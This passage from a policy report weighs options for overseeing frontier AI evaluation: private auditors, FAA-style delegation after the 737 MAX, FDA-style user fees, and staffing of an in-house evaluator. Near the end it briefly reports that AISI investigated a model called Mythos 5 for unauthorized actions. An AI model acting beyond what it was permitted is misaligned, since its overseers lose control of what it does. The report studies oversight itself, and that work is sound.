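The larger weakness is that each company would choose and pay its own auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, although it picks many of them because they look risky.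 Its 2025 budget was about $400 million, more than four times AISI's. Supervising private auditors can therefore be a large job in itself, although AI has far fewer companies to audit.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in a field experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the study can't show how much random assignment achieved alone.

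The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and pay for the system with industry fees. The fees would be optional, so the companies that most wanted a friendly auditor could stay out. The proposal also argues that private auditors are more useful now because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. CAISI's experience supports this argument, since the White House could remove its director within days but couldn't dismiss a private auditor so easily.

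Private testers may still depend on developers for tokens. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. Ownership can also create a conflict of interest. In October 2026, the data company Scale published a benchmark for chemical risks built through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partnership is a cheap way for a small center to get a new test, but Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

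Two private-audit schemes have moved beyond proposals. In September 2026, California's governor signed laws creating a framework for verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state is to certify verifiers by 2028, according to Stan. The White House accord of September 29 is vaguer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an outside auditor or what independence requires. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then approve them. Desai's firm sells audits and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

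In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan turned the audit part of their draft into the narrower FRONTIER Act. The July bill includes independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

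A license can't guarantee a good audit while experts still disagree about how to do one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the third-party audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules rely on methods that don't yet exist. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise says tests that measure what assessors want them to are notoriously hard to build. Private auditors might help develop better methods, but until they do, a licensing official has to judge methods that may be only months old.

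### Company staff under government supervision

AI companies' employees have the best access to their models and don't need a government budget for tokens. An agency could approve their test plans, watch some of the runs and check the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used this approach for decades. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen and managed the employees who certify parts of its planes on the FAA's behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

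The 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2016, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers didn't. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

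An international panel that included nine foreign aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans independently. It also found that the oversight office had few engineers and that some had limited experience. A House transportation committee inquiry found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. More engineers would have helped the FAA assess Boeing's plans, but would not have stopped managers from overruling its experts.

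In a 2016 Boeing survey quoted by the House committee, 39% of responding employees reported possible undue pressure in their certification work. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 and required the FAA to approve the employees who do this work. Four years later, an expert panel found that Boeing had improved its system but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions on salaries and layoffs.

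An AI developer could easily repeat the MCAS failure without meaning to. Suppose an evaluator approves a test plan for a model with a limited set of tools, and the company later gives the model internet access and a larger token budget. If the company's testers treat this as a minor update, the government's approval will cover only the earlier version. A supervisor must be told about such changes and be able to recognize which ones matter.

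The FAA had a practical reason to delegate certification work. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending the system, so the estimate may be high, but even a fraction of it would be a huge expansion. IFP's equipped center for AI evaluation would need only about 184 people and $84 million a year, so saving money is a much weaker reason to let AI companies certify themselves.

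### Industry fees for public staff

Before 1992, general appropriations funded the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and companies complained about long delays. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees and the FDA agreed to meet review deadlines. The fee for a new drug application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Industry now pays about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs.

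GAO found that the fees let the FDA increase its review staff by 77% in the first eight years. The median approval time for a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Approval times had already begun to fall before the law, so the fees can't account for the whole drop, but the extra reviewers almost certainly helped.

The evidence on whether the fees compromised safety is mixed. According to GAO, 3.10% of the drugs the FDA approved in the eight years before the law were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% in the following eight years, a small difference that could easily be chance. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more than five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the pattern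 is real, the harm came from rushing to meet deadlines rather than from a wish to please the companies that paid the fees, but the companies had obtained those deadlines in exchange for the fees.

The law also gave companies some influence over which work got money. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and the goals they pay for. For the first ten years, the agency couldn't spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market. Under a similar rule for AI, fees could pay for fast tests before a model's release but not for investigating problems that appeared afterward.

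The Great American AI Act draft includes a stronger version of such fees. It would let CAISSI charge large frontier developers and licensed auditors enough to cover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. The FDA has to wait for an appropriation, so during the 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018, it could keep reviewing drugs with leftover fees but couldn't accept new applications that required a fee.

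If CAISSI tested 20 models a year, an $84 million budget would require an average fee of $4.2 million per model, slightly less than the FDA's fee for a new drug. American companies might also have to pay for tests of foreign open-weight models, since the developers of those models would have little reason to pay CAISSI. A fee based on revenue would be easier on smaller companies than a flat fee for each release.

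Fees don't raise salaries unless Congress also changes the pay rules. Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would let CAISSI pay technical staff up to the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. That is enough to compete with METR but below the usual starting salary for an Anthropic research engineer. The section establishing the center would expire after three years, which would make it hard to promise anyone a secure job. Fees also wouldn't protect staff from politicians. In 2025, the Trump administration announced cuts of about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, even though fees provided nearly half of the agency's budget.

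The EPIC Act would create a foundation, similar to the one that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to raise voluntary private contributions for NIST. The foundation could hire a visiting expert or pay for a new test environment without following all the federal rules. FAS doubts that it could support large-scale technical work for long.

The foundation would also need strict rules on donations. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a $100 million trial of moderate drinking after finding that its employees had solicited money from alcohol companies. The companies had agreed to pay about two-thirds of the cost through NIH's foundation, and reviewers concluded that the planned trial was likely to show benefits while missing some harms. An AI company could similarly pay for research on the risks it preferred to discuss. It would be safer for the foundation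 to pool donations and let people with no ties to the donors choose the projects.

### How much expertise the government has to keep

Federal purchasing rules allow an agency to sponsor an FFRDC only if the government has enough expertise to judge its work objectively. FAS says CAISSI would provide this expertise. But the new laboratory would recruit from the same small group of specialists and could offer higher pay. If the laboratory hired CAISSI's best engineers, its work would improve, but the government would be less able to tell whether its results were right.

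The best argument for keeping only a small team in government is that judging a test takes fewer people than running it. The team could choose which risks to examine, keep some test tasks private, read transcripts and repeat a sample of the tests run by outside organizations. Those organizations could hire specialists the government can't, including foreign researchers for unclassified work. Several auditors might also find flaws that a single government team would miss.

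As a rough example, suppose outsiders test 20 models a year and a core of 30 people repeats five of the tests. At IFP's cost per employee, the staff would cost $10.5 million. Tokens for five thorough tests would add $4.4 million. The total, about $15 million, is roughly what CAISSI had in fiscal 2026. If four of the 20 tests were badly wrong, a random five would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one were wrong, the chance would be 25%. Random checks would therefore often expose a careless auditor, but they would usually miss a single disastrous mistake. For this reason, the core should repeat the tests of the most dangerous models every time and choose only the others at random.

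The main argument for a full in-house body is that evaluators learn to judge tests, and find problems in their own methods, by building and running them. An engineer who has never built a scaffold may not notice that an auditor's agent ran out of tokens halfway through an attack. When AISI's staff reran their own tests, they discovered that their old token budgets were too small. AISI was also able to investigate Mythos 5's unauthorized actions because it had researchers to spare. A small core that only checked reports might approve an outdated method for months. A full body can also respond to an emergency without finding an auditor, negotiating access or waiting for a company's permission to publish.

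That argument is strongest for new risks, which don't yet have an agreed, reliable test. It is weaker for established tests, such as running a known set of hacking tasks on a new open-weight model, which a competent outside group can do just as well. A full in-house body is also exposed to political pressure, as when CAISSI was ordered to stop publishing. Outside testers would therefore be useful even if the government could afford to do everything itself.

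A full AI evaluator costs little compared with aircraft certification, so a government can reasonably do more than the minimum. At the least, its staff should carry out some complete tests in every major area of risk, from building the tasks to reading the transcripts. Thirty people would probably be too few for that if they also had to license auditors, write rules and answer ministers' questions. IFP's limited center, with about 57 people, is a more plausible minimum, though nobody has tested that number.

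The government also needs these staff before it delegates the work. Under the draft Great American AI Act, audits would begin within a year of passage. In that time, CAISSI would have to write the licensing rules, examine applicants' methods and approve enough auditors for every large developer. At the average speed of federal hiring, staff recruited after the law passed would have about eight months to do all of this.
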